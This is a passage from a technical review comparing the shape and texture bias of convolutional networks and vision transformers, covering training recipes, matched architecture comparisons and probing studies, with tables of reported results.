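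Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolution prevents a network from learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, but a BagNet with a receptive field of 17 pixels learned the small letters better. They conclude that the texture bias of ordinary CNNs comes from training on ImageNet and not from the architecture. The experiment supports this for networks with wide enough receptive fields, although a network that can learn shape when the labels require it may not prefer shape when texture also works.

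### Stylized images

Training on Stylized ImageNet doesn't reward a network for using texture, because the images are repainted so that a picture of a cat may have the texture of a seascape. The repainting preserves mainly the contours and their layout.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on these images and again measured a shape bias of 81%. They also tested networks on a 16-category version of Stylized ImageNet, where the original ResNet-50 scored 37.1% and a network trained on both ordinary and stylized images scored 91.0%. After further training on ordinary photographs alone, the second network's score fell to 45.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 74.6% to 76.7%. Ordinary ImageNet training therefore fails to teach networks to recognize stylized images well, and it can remove most of this ability from a network that already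 has it.

A high shape bias after stylized training doesn't mean that the network has switched to low spatial frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered test images to keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies, then averaged the share of its accuracy that each network kept. The average was 0.56 for the network trained only on stylized images and 0.63 for the original ResNet-50. Shape bias and tolerance of this filtering tended to rise together across all 48 networks (rank correlation 0.66), but this exception counts against the smoothing hypothesis's assumption that shape and coarse detail are the same.

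The cue-conflict test may also overstate the shape bias of networks trained on Stylized ImageNet. Style transfer produces both sets of images, so these networks have practiced ignoring the kind of distortion in the test. Doshi and colleagues found that stylized training did little to help networks recognize rearranged pieces, so at least part of what the networks learn is probably about local contours.

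### Blurred images

Blur is a less artificial way to make texture unreliable. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight CNN architectures in three ways: on clear images, on mostly clear images with some blur, and on strongly blurred images mixed with clear ones. In the strong-blur training, the standard deviation of the blur was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability, so only a fifth of the images stayed clear.

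Training with weak blur shifted the networks' answers slightly towards shape in all 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. Training with strong blur shifted them much further, though still not to the human level. Jang and Tong also showed the networks striped patterns and found that units in the networks trained with strong blur responded most to wider stripes. In two example images, these networks also gave more weight to coherent parts such as a bottle's cap or a dog's head, while the ordinary networks relied on scattered patches of texture.

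Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found a much smaller benefit. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on about 40,000 photographs in 16 categories. Blurring a random half of the images, with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, raised its shape bias only slightly. Blurring had little effect on shape bias in networks trained on 1,000 classes, but those scores are hard to interpret because the networks matched neither the shape nor the texture in most cue-conflict images.

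The strength of the blur may explain why the two studies differ. Jang and Tong blurred four fifths of the images in their strong condition, and some of them twice as heavily. Their weak condition gave a small gain, as Yoshihara and colleagues' training did.

Yoshihara and colleagues also show why a higher shape bias can mislead. Of their three blur schedules, blurring every training image raised shape bias the most, but it also significantly reduced accuracy on Stylized ImageNet. This means the network had become worse at recognising objects without their usual texture.

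Another test greyed out half the tiles of each picture, which kept the overall layout but removed much of the local detail. People lose little accuracy on such pictures. The CNNs lost much more, and mixing blurred and clear images in training didn't help. Blur training made the networks good at recognising blurred objects but no better at using the arrangement of parts.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

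Gavrikov and Keuper's collection lets us compare these methods on the same tests. All 48 networks have an unmodified ResNet-50 architecture, and none was trained on images from outside ImageNet. The table shows seven of them. DeepAugment and AugMix distort images in varied ways and mix the results. "Conflicting images" have the shape of one class and the texture of another, and are labelled by shape. The scores on stylized images are again based on 16 categories, so they are much higher than Hermann and colleagues' scores for 1,000 classes.

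| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 21% | 76.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| Modern torchvision recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Conflicting images | 28% | 76.2% | 27.9% | 64.5% |
| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 18.6% | 40.0% |
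| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |

Shape bias is a poor predictor of how well these networks recognise shapes. Networks trained with noise had almost the same shape bias as those trained with DeepAugment and AugMix combined, but their accuracy on sketches differed by more than 12 points. The modern torchvision recipe lowered shape bias but improved recognition of sketches. Strong adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, but it lowered accuracy on sketches by more than 5 points and raised accuracy on stylized images by only 3.

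Gavrikov and Keuper compared one series of adversarially trained networks whose training allowed progressively larger changes to each pixel. Shape bias rose at every step, from 37% to 45%, 54%, 62% and 72%. Accuracy on stylized images peaked at 45.8% in the middle of the series and then fell to 40.0%. After that peak, shape bias must have risen because texture answers declined faster than shape answers, or because of changes specific to the cue-conflict images.

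By contrast, training on DeepAugment and AugMix clearly improved recognition when texture was missing or misleading. Reporting shape and texture answers separately helps distinguish such cases, but it isn't quite enough, because weaker texture recognition can also turn some answers into shape answers.

A classifier may also ignore shape information that the network already has. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, taken just before the final averaging, and tested how well they identified shape and texture in cue-conflict images. The classifiers were 66.2% accurate for shape and 80.9% for texture, where chance was 6.25%. The network's own classifier identified the shape far less often. Some training recipes may therefore raise shape bias by changing how much weight the last layers give to existing features, while improving the features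 themselves only a little.

Across the 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. But when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias and gave more shape answers. Both results can hold because a better architecture can extract more information of every kind, while training that suppresses texture removes a cue that is useful on ImageNet. A correlation between accuracy and shape bias in a mixed set of downloaded models is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

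### The amount and kind of data

Two studies that Gavrikov and Keuper cite, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), found that networks with more training data tended to have a higher shape bias. But the model in the second study is also more than 200 times as large as ViT-B, which makes it hard to separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

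Training on a larger dataset doesn't always raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained with an additional 100 million photographs from Flickr. It performed better overall than the original ResNet-50 but had the same shape bias, 21%. This is only one network, so more data could still have an effect in ViTs, where it may explain ViT-base's lead over DeiT-base.

The distinctions that the labels require may matter more than the number of images. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and Hermann and colleagues point out that separating animals with nearly the same outline requires attention to their coats. Consistent with this, Yoshihara and colleagues found that the filters in AlexNet's first layer picked up finer detail after training on 1,000 classes than on 16. They suggest that narrower classes require finer features. But the 1,000-class network also had about 30 times as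 many training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### Training without class labels

If training on class labels makes networks rely on texture, a different objective might make them rely more on shape. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on four tasks that don't use labels. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on ImageNet, so that they could run the cue-conflict test on every network.

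- In rotation prediction, the network says whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Exemplar training teaches it to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph, some of them in greyscale.
- BigBiGAN trains it together with a network that generates images.
- SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, brings together the features of two altered versions of one photograph and pushes apart the features of different photographs.

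| Objective | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| Rotation prediction | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Class labels with SimCLR's augmentation | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

Rotation prediction raised the ratio by more than 10 points but raised shape answers by less than one point. Nearly all the change came from the network matching the texture less often. Fur looks much the same upside down, so learning texture would have helped the network little on this task. If the paper had reported only the ratio, readers could easily have mistaken the result for better shape recognition.

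SimCLR's high shape bias comes mostly from its augmentation, which includes colour distortion and blur. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on ordinary class labels with the same augmentation, its shape bias was even higher. They therefore consider augmentation more important than the training objective.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that shape bias varies among networks trained without labels. Among their ResNet-50s, DINO and SwAV scored 18%, slightly below the original recipe, and SimCLRv2 scored 23%. MoCo v3 scored 30% after 100 passes through the data and 33% after 1,000. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 20.5% to 25.5%, so longer training improved sketch recognition more than it raised shape bias.

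Masked-image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, could favour either shape or texture. Filling in fur requires knowledge of texture, while completing a hidden leg requires some knowledge of the animal's form. This training made both ViT-S and ResNet-50 more tolerant of missing patches, but that doesn't show which cue it favours, since a network can identify an object from the texture of the patches that remain.

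### Learning from language

Captions can describe an object's parts and activities, whereas a class label only identifies one of 1,000 categories. SigLIP did much better on the anagram test than the ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, which suggests that training with language might help models use shape, but SigLIP was also trained on more images.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, avoided this problem by adding language to ordinary training on labelled images. A language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns a written description of each class into a vector. If $S_v$ holds the similarities between the features of the $N$ images in a batch, and $S_l$ the similarities between the descriptions of their classes, the training loss is

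$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second trains the network to make image features similar where the language model's features for the descriptions are similar. For example, if the descriptions of a cat and a tiger are similar, photographs of the two should have more similar features than photographs of a cat and a truck. Another version drops the second term and instead passes the image features through a fixed language model before they reach the classifier.

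Both versions shifted answers towards shape on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The paper plots this result but doesn't give the values. Both also lost less accuracy than the ordinary network as stylization became stronger, which suggests that the shift didn't come only from using texture less.

It is less clear whether the meaning of the descriptions caused the shift. In a different test, where hair colour was a misleading cue to a person's gender, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%, but descriptions assigned to the wrong classes raised it to 68.9%. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on the descriptions being correct. Gowda and colleagues didn't repeat this control for shape bias.

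Gowda and colleagues also compared architectures on 100 ImageNet classes. The extra loss raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a ViT's from 54.8% to only 56.2%. They suggest that self-attention may already capture part of what language adds. But the ViT's accuracy was low to begin with, so training on so few images may have left it with more basic problems that descriptions can't fix. The comparison measured only accuracy on photographs, so it doesn't directly show whether the extra loss changed either model's use of shape.

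### The spread within ResNet-50 and the gap between families

Depending on training, ResNet-50's shape bias ranges from 13% to 81%, a spread of 68 points. In Kim and colleagues' cue-conflict results, the plain ViTs scored 8 and 14 points higher than ResNet-50. Training can therefore shift shape bias within one architecture by about five times the usual gap between the two families.

Hermann and colleagues' comparisons of architectures support the same conclusion. They replaced every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with attention over a neighbourhood seven positions wide, and trained it with the same settings as an ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary network. Local attention by itself evidently doesn't increase the use of shape, though the experiment didn't test attention across the whole image. Three CNNs designed to resemble the visual system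 of primates scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. This range is fairly wide, but much narrower than the range that training produced in ResNet-50.

The 68-point spread overstates how much training matters in ordinary comparisons, because the highest values come from models trained on stylized images or with strong adversarial training, and few downloaded models have had either. With modern recipes designed for accuracy, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 13% to 22%, no higher than with the basic recipe and lower than the plain ViTs. The augmentations in DeiT's recipe therefore do not by themselves explain why a DeiT might have a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50, unless they affect ViTs and CNNs differently.

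Fairly ordinary changes to training can still shift shape bias enough to hide or reverse the gap. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 16.6 points, more than ViT-B's lead, and reduced its accuracy on photographs by less than one point. A CNN and a ViT whose training differs only in these three augmentations could therefore show a gap of the usual size even if architecture had no effect.

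## What remains of the difference when training is matched

Training can shift shape bias so much that comparing a ViT with a CNN shows the effect of architecture only if the two are trained alike. The studies that come closest to this differ in what they match, and their results range from a clearly stronger shape bias in the ViT to a clearly stronger one in the CNN.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

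Six things can affect the result:

- The data, including images from any earlier round of training.
- The augmentations, such as colour distortion or CutMix.
- The objective, such as predicting class labels or matching images to captions.
- The schedule, meaning the number of passes through the data (epochs), the optimiser and the learning rates.
- The size, in both parameters and computation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 both have about 306 million parameters, but the version with smaller patches needs four times as much computation.
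- The accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a network that recognises more objects will tend to give more shape answers.

It is hard to satisfy all six conditions at once. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same 300-epoch recipe. DeiT-S reached 79.9% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 78.1%. To compare networks of equal accuracy, they had to switch to ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S.

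Even an identical training recipe can favour one architecture. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S scored 79.6% when both used a recipe tuned for ResNet-50. When both used a recipe tuned for DeiT-S, DeiT-S led with 80.4% to ResNet-50's 79.2%.

The optimiser is part of the reason. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, whereas AdamW adapts the step size to each weight. Bai and colleagues explain that ViTs need this adaptation because gradients in attention layers vary greatly in size. ResNet-50 doesn't need it, and switching to AdamW lowered its accuracy by one point. ViTs also overfit more easily without strong augmentation. In adversarial training, DeiT-S's accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.6 points when it was trained with a CNN's recipe, while strong augmentation made ResNet-50's training unstable.

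Researchers can instead train each network with its own best recipe, but then the training differs again. The best recipe is also usually the one that makes the network most accurate on photographs, which may not be the one that makes it use shape most.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues mainly compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, DeiT-S. Both were trained on ImageNet-1k with class labels for 100 epochs, and they were closely matched in size (25 million and 22 million parameters) and in accuracy on photographs. However, DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, while ResNet-50 was trained with SGD and none of these augmentations.

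They then retrained ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's recipe. They also searched for a better recipe, keeping SGD but lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps. The table lists the results of this search under "smooth schedule".

| Network and recipe | Photographs | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 76.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, smooth schedule | 77.4% | 8.4% |
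| ResNet-50, smooth schedule, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 7.1% |
| ResNet-50, smooth schedule, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, smooth schedule, all three augmentations | 76.4% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50, smooth schedule, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 13.0% |

When trained with the same recipe, DeiT-S scored 4.8 points higher than ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet. Bai and colleagues searched for a better ResNet-50 recipe, and the best one cut the gap to 2.2 points. They conclude that the recipe isn't the main reason for the gap, even though a better recipe closed more than half of it.

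The remaining 2.2-point difference may understate the effect of architecture, because ResNet-50 was trained with five different sets of augmentations and DeiT-S with only one. Adding CutMix to the best ResNet-50 recipe lowered its score from 10.8% to 9.1%, which fits the idea that CutMix favours texture. DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, so it might also do better without it.

Pinto and colleagues object that such a short schedule, with some of DeiT's usual regularisation removed, makes DeiT-S perform well below its best. However, the ViTs also led after 300 epochs with the full DeiT recipe. DeiT-S scored 15.1% on Stylized ImageNet, compared with 11.9% for the equally accurate ResNet-101, and DeiT-B scored 17.9%, compared with 13.6% for ResNet-200.

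Training one network to copy the other's answers didn't remove the gap either. ResNet-50 scored 9.8% on Stylized ImageNet after learning from DeiT-S, and DeiT-S scored 11.9% after learning from ResNet-50.

Training did remove the gap in another test with misleading texture. In a texture patch attack, a program pastes up to four textured patches, chosen to cause errors, over at most 10% of a photograph. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. CutMix gives a network practice at ignoring pasted rectangles. The same augmentation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, so a matched result on one test can't be generalized to every kind of texture use.

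Bai and colleagues attribute DeiT's lead on Stylized ImageNet to self-attention. Their evidence is a hybrid that feeds the output of a ResNet-18 stage into a small DeiT. The hybrid scored 2.5 points higher than ResNet-50 but lower than DeiT-S. It has attention but doesn't cut the image into patches, so its lower score could equally mean that patching helps. Wang and colleagues later got CNNs without attention to match DeiT-S by giving them a coarse first layer. The gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S therefore seems to be architectural, but it needn't come from attention.

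*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* uses a weaker control. The researchers retrained its CNN, a modified ResNet-50 called BiT, with DeiT's augmentations, but they did not match the rest of the training recipe or the models' accuracy. DeiT-S was more accurate than both versions of BiT on ordinary photographs.

Most of the ViTs still gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than either BiT on cue-conflict images. Higher general accuracy could explain the extra shape answers but not the smaller number of texture answers, since a more accurate network should also recognise textures better. The optimiser or schedule could explain both. The ViTs' lead also grew when networks trained on photographs had to classify paintings, sketches and quick line drawings, which contain progressively less colour and texture.

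### ViT and ConvNeXt

Pinto and colleagues compared newer networks, all trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k with class labels. They matched the sizes of the Base models but kept each network's own training recipe so that it would perform at its best. They report how often a network's answer matched the shape in a cue-conflict image, but not how often it matched the texture, which is also needed to calculate shape bias.

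| Network | Parameters, in millions | Photographs | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 25 | 74.0% | 31.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0% | 30.8% |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3% | 35.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4% | 47.2% |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8% | 30.1% |

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 gave almost the same share of shape answers. But ViT-B/16 was 7.5 points less accurate on photographs, so the two networks may still weigh shape and texture differently. Among the Large models, the ViT's share of shape answers was 12 points higher than ConvNeXt's. The ViT's larger size doesn't seem to be the reason, because ConvNeXt-XL has 348 million parameters and gave only 37.0% shape answers.

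Pinto and colleagues conclude that self-attention isn't enough to prevent a bias towards texture. The results for the two Swins support this, since each gave fewer shape answers than the ConvNeXt of the same size. The broader claim that the two families are about equally biased fits the Base models much better than the Large ones.

The way researchers prepare the test images can favour one network. Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped the images the same way for every network. When they switched to the settings the timm library recommends for each network, BiT-R50x1's accuracy on photographs rose from 74.0% to 80.1%, while ConvNeXt-B's stayed the same. They did not repeat the cue-conflict test with these settings, so BiT's 31.1% on that test may be too low.

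Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, matched accuracy more closely. They compared two supervised networks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, both trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. Both scored 85.5% on ImageNet, with 87 and 89 million parameters and similar amounts of computation. They also compared a second pair with the same architectures, trained by the CLIP method on captioned images from LAION-400M. Without further training, these scored 67.0% and 66.3% on ImageNet.

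The table gives shape bias for these pairs and for other sizes. The Large and Huge CLIP models trained on a bigger collection, LAION-2B.

| Size | ViT, class labels | ConvNeXt, class labels | ViT, CLIP | ConvNeXt, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35.0% | 31.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Base | 39.8% | 33.3% | 46.4% | 45.9% |
| Large | 51.3% | 39.8% | 53.9% | 56.9% |
| Huge | 57.1% | 41.3% | 58.5% | 67.0% |

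With class labels, the ViT had a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt at every size, and its lead grew from 3 to 16 points. With CLIP training, which uses captions, the ViT led by only half a point among the Base models, and ConvNeXt led by 8.5 points among the Huge ones. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution may favour texture because it works locally. But ConvNeXt's filters are just as local when it is trained on captions, so locality can't put it at a fixed disadvantage.

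None of these pairs had fully matched training. Vishniakov and colleagues used publicly available models and could not control how many images each had trained on. The supervised ViT used the training recipe from Touvron, Cord and Jégou's *DeiT III*, and ConvNeXt used its own. The DeiT III recipe was adapted from one for ResNet-50, and its augmentations include blurring images and converting them to greyscale. Since blur and colour distortion raise shape bias in ResNet-50, they could explain some of the supervised ViT's lead.

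### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies rarely match more than the data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects drawn only as dots or short line segments. Among networks trained on ImageNet-1k, CNNs averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, not a significant difference. Line segments, unlike dots, show the direction of a contour, and if anything CNNs gained more from this. They scored 10.1 points higher on segments than on dots, compared with 7.8 points for ViTs. The difference between these gains had a p-value of 0.016, which missed the study's threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the usual one of 0.05.

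*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports a shape bias of 36% for Swin-L, 35% for ConvNeXt-L and 20% for ResNet-152. ResNeXt101, a CNN design older than ViTs, scored highest of the four at 43%. Differences in training could explain any of these gaps.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained a CNN and a ViT on the same artificial task of naming one of four shapes. In training, each shape usually appeared with one particular texture out of four. When shape and texture later conflicted, the CNN answered by texture in 88% of cases and by shape in 6%, while the ViT answered by texture in 94% and by shape in 4%. The ViT relied on texture despite its use of attention when texture was a good guide to the label. The networks were tiny and the task was simple, so the result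 doesn't show how large the gap would be on ImageNet.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) presents a training recipe that imitates how human vision develops after birth. The recipe substantially raised shape bias in every type of network tested, though only one copy of each was trained. The benefits are evidently not limited to one architecture, but the results don't show whether they are equally large across architectures.

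No one has yet made this kind of matched comparison using the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues tested ConvNeXts, as well as ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 models with strong augmentation, and these models would be a natural starting point.

### What ConvNeXt borrows from transformers

Besides its patch-style first layer and wide filters, ConvNeXt has fewer activation and normalisation layers than a ResNet. It also uses the GELU activation function and layer normalisation, both common in transformers. A small gap between ConvNeXt and ViT could therefore mean that these shared design choices make both networks use shape. It could also mean that architecture matters little once both have modern training and enough data.

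Bai and colleagues found that after adversarial training, ResNet-50 classified 32.3% of attacked images correctly and DeiT-S 40.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with GELU, which DeiT-S also uses, closed the gap by raising ResNet-50's score to 40.3%. The attacks made tiny, deliberate changes to pixels, so this result doesn't show that GELU affects the use of shape.

In Pinto and colleagues' results, however, BiT-R50x1 gave as many shape answers as ConvNeXt-B, even though its design is much closer to an ordinary ResNet. The design choices that ConvNeXt borrowed from transformers were therefore not necessary for that score, although the two networks had different training recipes. Researchers could separate the effects of design and training by measuring shape use at each step from ResNet to ConvNeXt with the recipe held fixed, as Liu and colleagues did for accuracy.

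### When architecture and recipe interact

If a training recipe affects one architecture more than the other, there is no single percentage of the gap that comes from architecture or from training. The following invented shape-bias scores show why.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20% | 24% |
| ViT | 26% | 40% |

The gap between the CNN with the old recipe and the ViT with the new one is 20 points. Suppose we change the recipe first. The CNN rises by 4 points, and switching to the ViT then adds 16, so architecture seems to cause 80% of the gap. If we change the architecture first, that adds 6 points and the new recipe adds 14, so architecture seems to cause only 30%. Both calculations are correct. If $Y$ is the score for each combination, the gap is

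$$
\begin{aligned}
Y_{\text{ViT,new}}-Y_{\text{CNN,old}}
&=(Y_{\text{CNN,new}}-Y_{\text{CNN,old}})+(Y_{\text{ViT,old}}-Y_{\text{CNN,old}})\\
&\quad+(Y_{\text{ViT,new}}-Y_{\text{ViT,old}}-Y_{\text{CNN,new}}+Y_{\text{CNN,old}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

With these numbers, the difference is 4 + 6 + 10 points. The last 10 points appear only when the ViT is trained with the new recipe, so neither the architecture nor the recipe alone accounts for them. We could split them evenly by convention, but the measurements don't determine how to divide them.

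In the results of Vishniakov and colleagues, the effect of architecture on shape bias depends on the kind of training, which here includes both the data and the objective. For the Base models, moving from class labels to CLIP training raised shape bias by 6.6 points in the ViT and 12.6 in ConvNeXt. For the Huge models, it raised shape bias by 1.4 points in the ViT and 25.7 in ConvNeXt.

Bai and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet with both training recipes, but tested DeiT-S only with its own. Without a score for DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50's recipe, we can't tell whether the effect of the recipe depends on the architecture. DeiT-S's recipe made almost no difference to ResNet-50's score, but we can't infer from that how much it contributed to DeiT-S's.

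### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table shows which combinations of range, patching and recipe have results in the studies discussed so far, either for shape bias on cue-conflict images or for accuracy on Stylized ImageNet. It covers networks trained on ImageNet-1k with class labels, including Swin, which was probably trained this way.

| How positions exchange information | Patches | Basic recipe | DeiT's recipe or a similar one |
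|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters (ResNet-50) | none | both measures | both measures |
| Small filters (modified ResNets) | 16 pixels | missing | Stylized ImageNet |
| Local attention (ResNet-50 with attention layers) | none | shape bias | missing |
| Local attention (Swin) | 4 pixels | missing | shape bias |
| Local attention | 16 pixels | missing | missing |
| Image-wide attention (hybrid) | none | missing | Stylized ImageNet |
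| Image-wide attention (DeiT-S) | 16 pixels | missing | both measures |

RepLKNet and MLP-Mixer combine information from distant parts of an image without using attention, so they add evidence about the effect of wide range without attention. However, neither belongs to a set of networks that differ only in these three factors.

Networks with attention can vary in attention range, first layer (with or without 16-pixel patches) and training recipe. Two options for each make eight combinations, of which researchers have tested three. No two of those three differ only in range or only in recipe. The most useful addition would be a DeiT-S trained with the usual recipe but with patches that attend only to their neighbours.

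## Where vision transformers hold shape and texture information

Shape bias is measured from a network's answers, so it can't show where in the network shape or texture information is held. Saying that a ViT layer "represents shape" can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that shape can be decoded from the layer. A linear probe can establish this if it works on images unlike its training images and outperforms both simple rules and the same probe on an untrained network.

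A stronger claim is that the classifier uses the information. To support this, a researcher has to change the information inside the network and see the answer change accordingly, while equally large changes elsewhere have less effect. Decoding isn't enough, because a classifier can ignore what a probe can read. Suppose that shape varies along a direction $w$ in the final features $f$, and that the score for "cat" is $u\cdot f$. Changing the shape information by an amount $a$ gives

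$$u\cdot(f+a\,w)=u\cdot f+a\,(u\cdot w),$$

so if $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, the score doesn't change at all. Ordinary ResNet-50s come fairly close to this case. Hermann and colleagues could decode the shape class of most cue-conflict images from their features, but the networks themselves seldom answered by shape.

The strongest claim is that a known set of components computes the shape information. The evidence is that these components can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network carries no relevant signal, and that the behaviour fails without them.

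### Separating objects from their background

In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers probed 25 pretrained ViTs for which patches belong to an object (the figure) and which to its background (the ground). For a patch with token $f$, each probe calculates the probability that the patch belongs to the object,

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}f+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained one probe per layer on photographs with a single dominant object, leaving out patches that straddle its outline. They chose each network's best layer using other photographs.

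They then applied the probes, without further training, to pictures with the same outlines but random textures or flat colours inside and outside the object. A probe that had only learned that fur usually belongs to an object should fail on these pictures. The table shows the share of patches that the probes labelled correctly for six of the networks. "Unfamiliar shapes" are random forms surrounded by background. In the last column, a curve divides the picture, and the convex side counts as the object.

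| Network or rule | Trained on | Photographs | New textures | Unfamiliar shapes | Convex side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | masked images and text, then class labels | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.0% |
| CLIP-L | captions | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2-L | images without labels | 96.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 67.7% |
| DeiT III-L | class labels | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 61.8% |
| AugReg-L | class labels | 97.1% | 90.9% | 86.7% | 62.6% |
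| FlexiViT-B | class labels | 95.8% | 85.8% | 78.7% | 55.5% |
| Patch position only | | 79.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 53.1% |
| Region area only | | 92.4% | 94.4% | 66.0% | 54.8% |

The result with new textures is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that receives the true regions and picks the object by area alone scores 94.4%, higher than nine of the 25 probes. The unfamiliar shapes are a better test because the researchers varied their sizes so that area reveals little about which region is the object. All 25 probes beat the simple rules on these shapes, though FlexiViT-B did so by only a few points.

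Probes on randomly initialised versions of the networks did much worse, so the ability comes from training, not from the ViT architecture alone. But the study included no CNNs, and a CNN might learn the same thing from the same training.

Probe accuracy on photographs rose over the first few layers and peaked near the middle of the network. Probes on the early layers did fairly well on photographs but fell to about chance on the altered pictures, which suggests that they relied on features that only tend to accompany objects. In the anagram experiments of Doshi and colleagues, restricting attention to nearby patches also harmed DINOv2 most in the middle of the network.

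Of the 12 kinds of ViT tested in both sizes, ten scored higher with new textures in the Large version than in the Base version. Networks trained on class labels tended to do worst, and AugReg and FlexiViT took the four lowest places. Class labels can't be the whole reason, because the best network, BEiT-3-L, was also trained on them in its last stage. The networks also differ in their training data.

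A network can encode the information even when a probe scores low. When the researchers trained new probes on the retextured pictures, FlexiViT-B reached 96.4%. Its tokens separated object from background, but along a different direction from the one that worked for photographs. Probes trained on the curved boundaries also did better, identifying the convex side for 88% to 98% of patches, compared with 56% to 73% for probes trained on photographs. The networks evidently encode which side is convex, but this is only weakly linked to what marks an object in a photograph.

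The researchers point out that their method can't show how a network uses this information for anything else. Finding the patches that make up a cat is also easier than recognising the outline as a cat's, so the results don't explain shape bias directly.

### Two answers from one network

Naseer and colleagues tried to get separate predictions from a single ViT. Training on stylized images alone had given their DeiT models a high shape bias but much lower accuracy on photographs. To avoid that loss, they added a "shape token" beside the class token. The class token learned to predict the correct labels, and the shape token learned to match the predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Both tokens received information from the same patches through the same layers.

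| Network and token | Accuracy on photographs | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, stylized images only, class token | 40.5% | 87% |
| DeiT-T with both tokens, class token | 71.8% | 35% |
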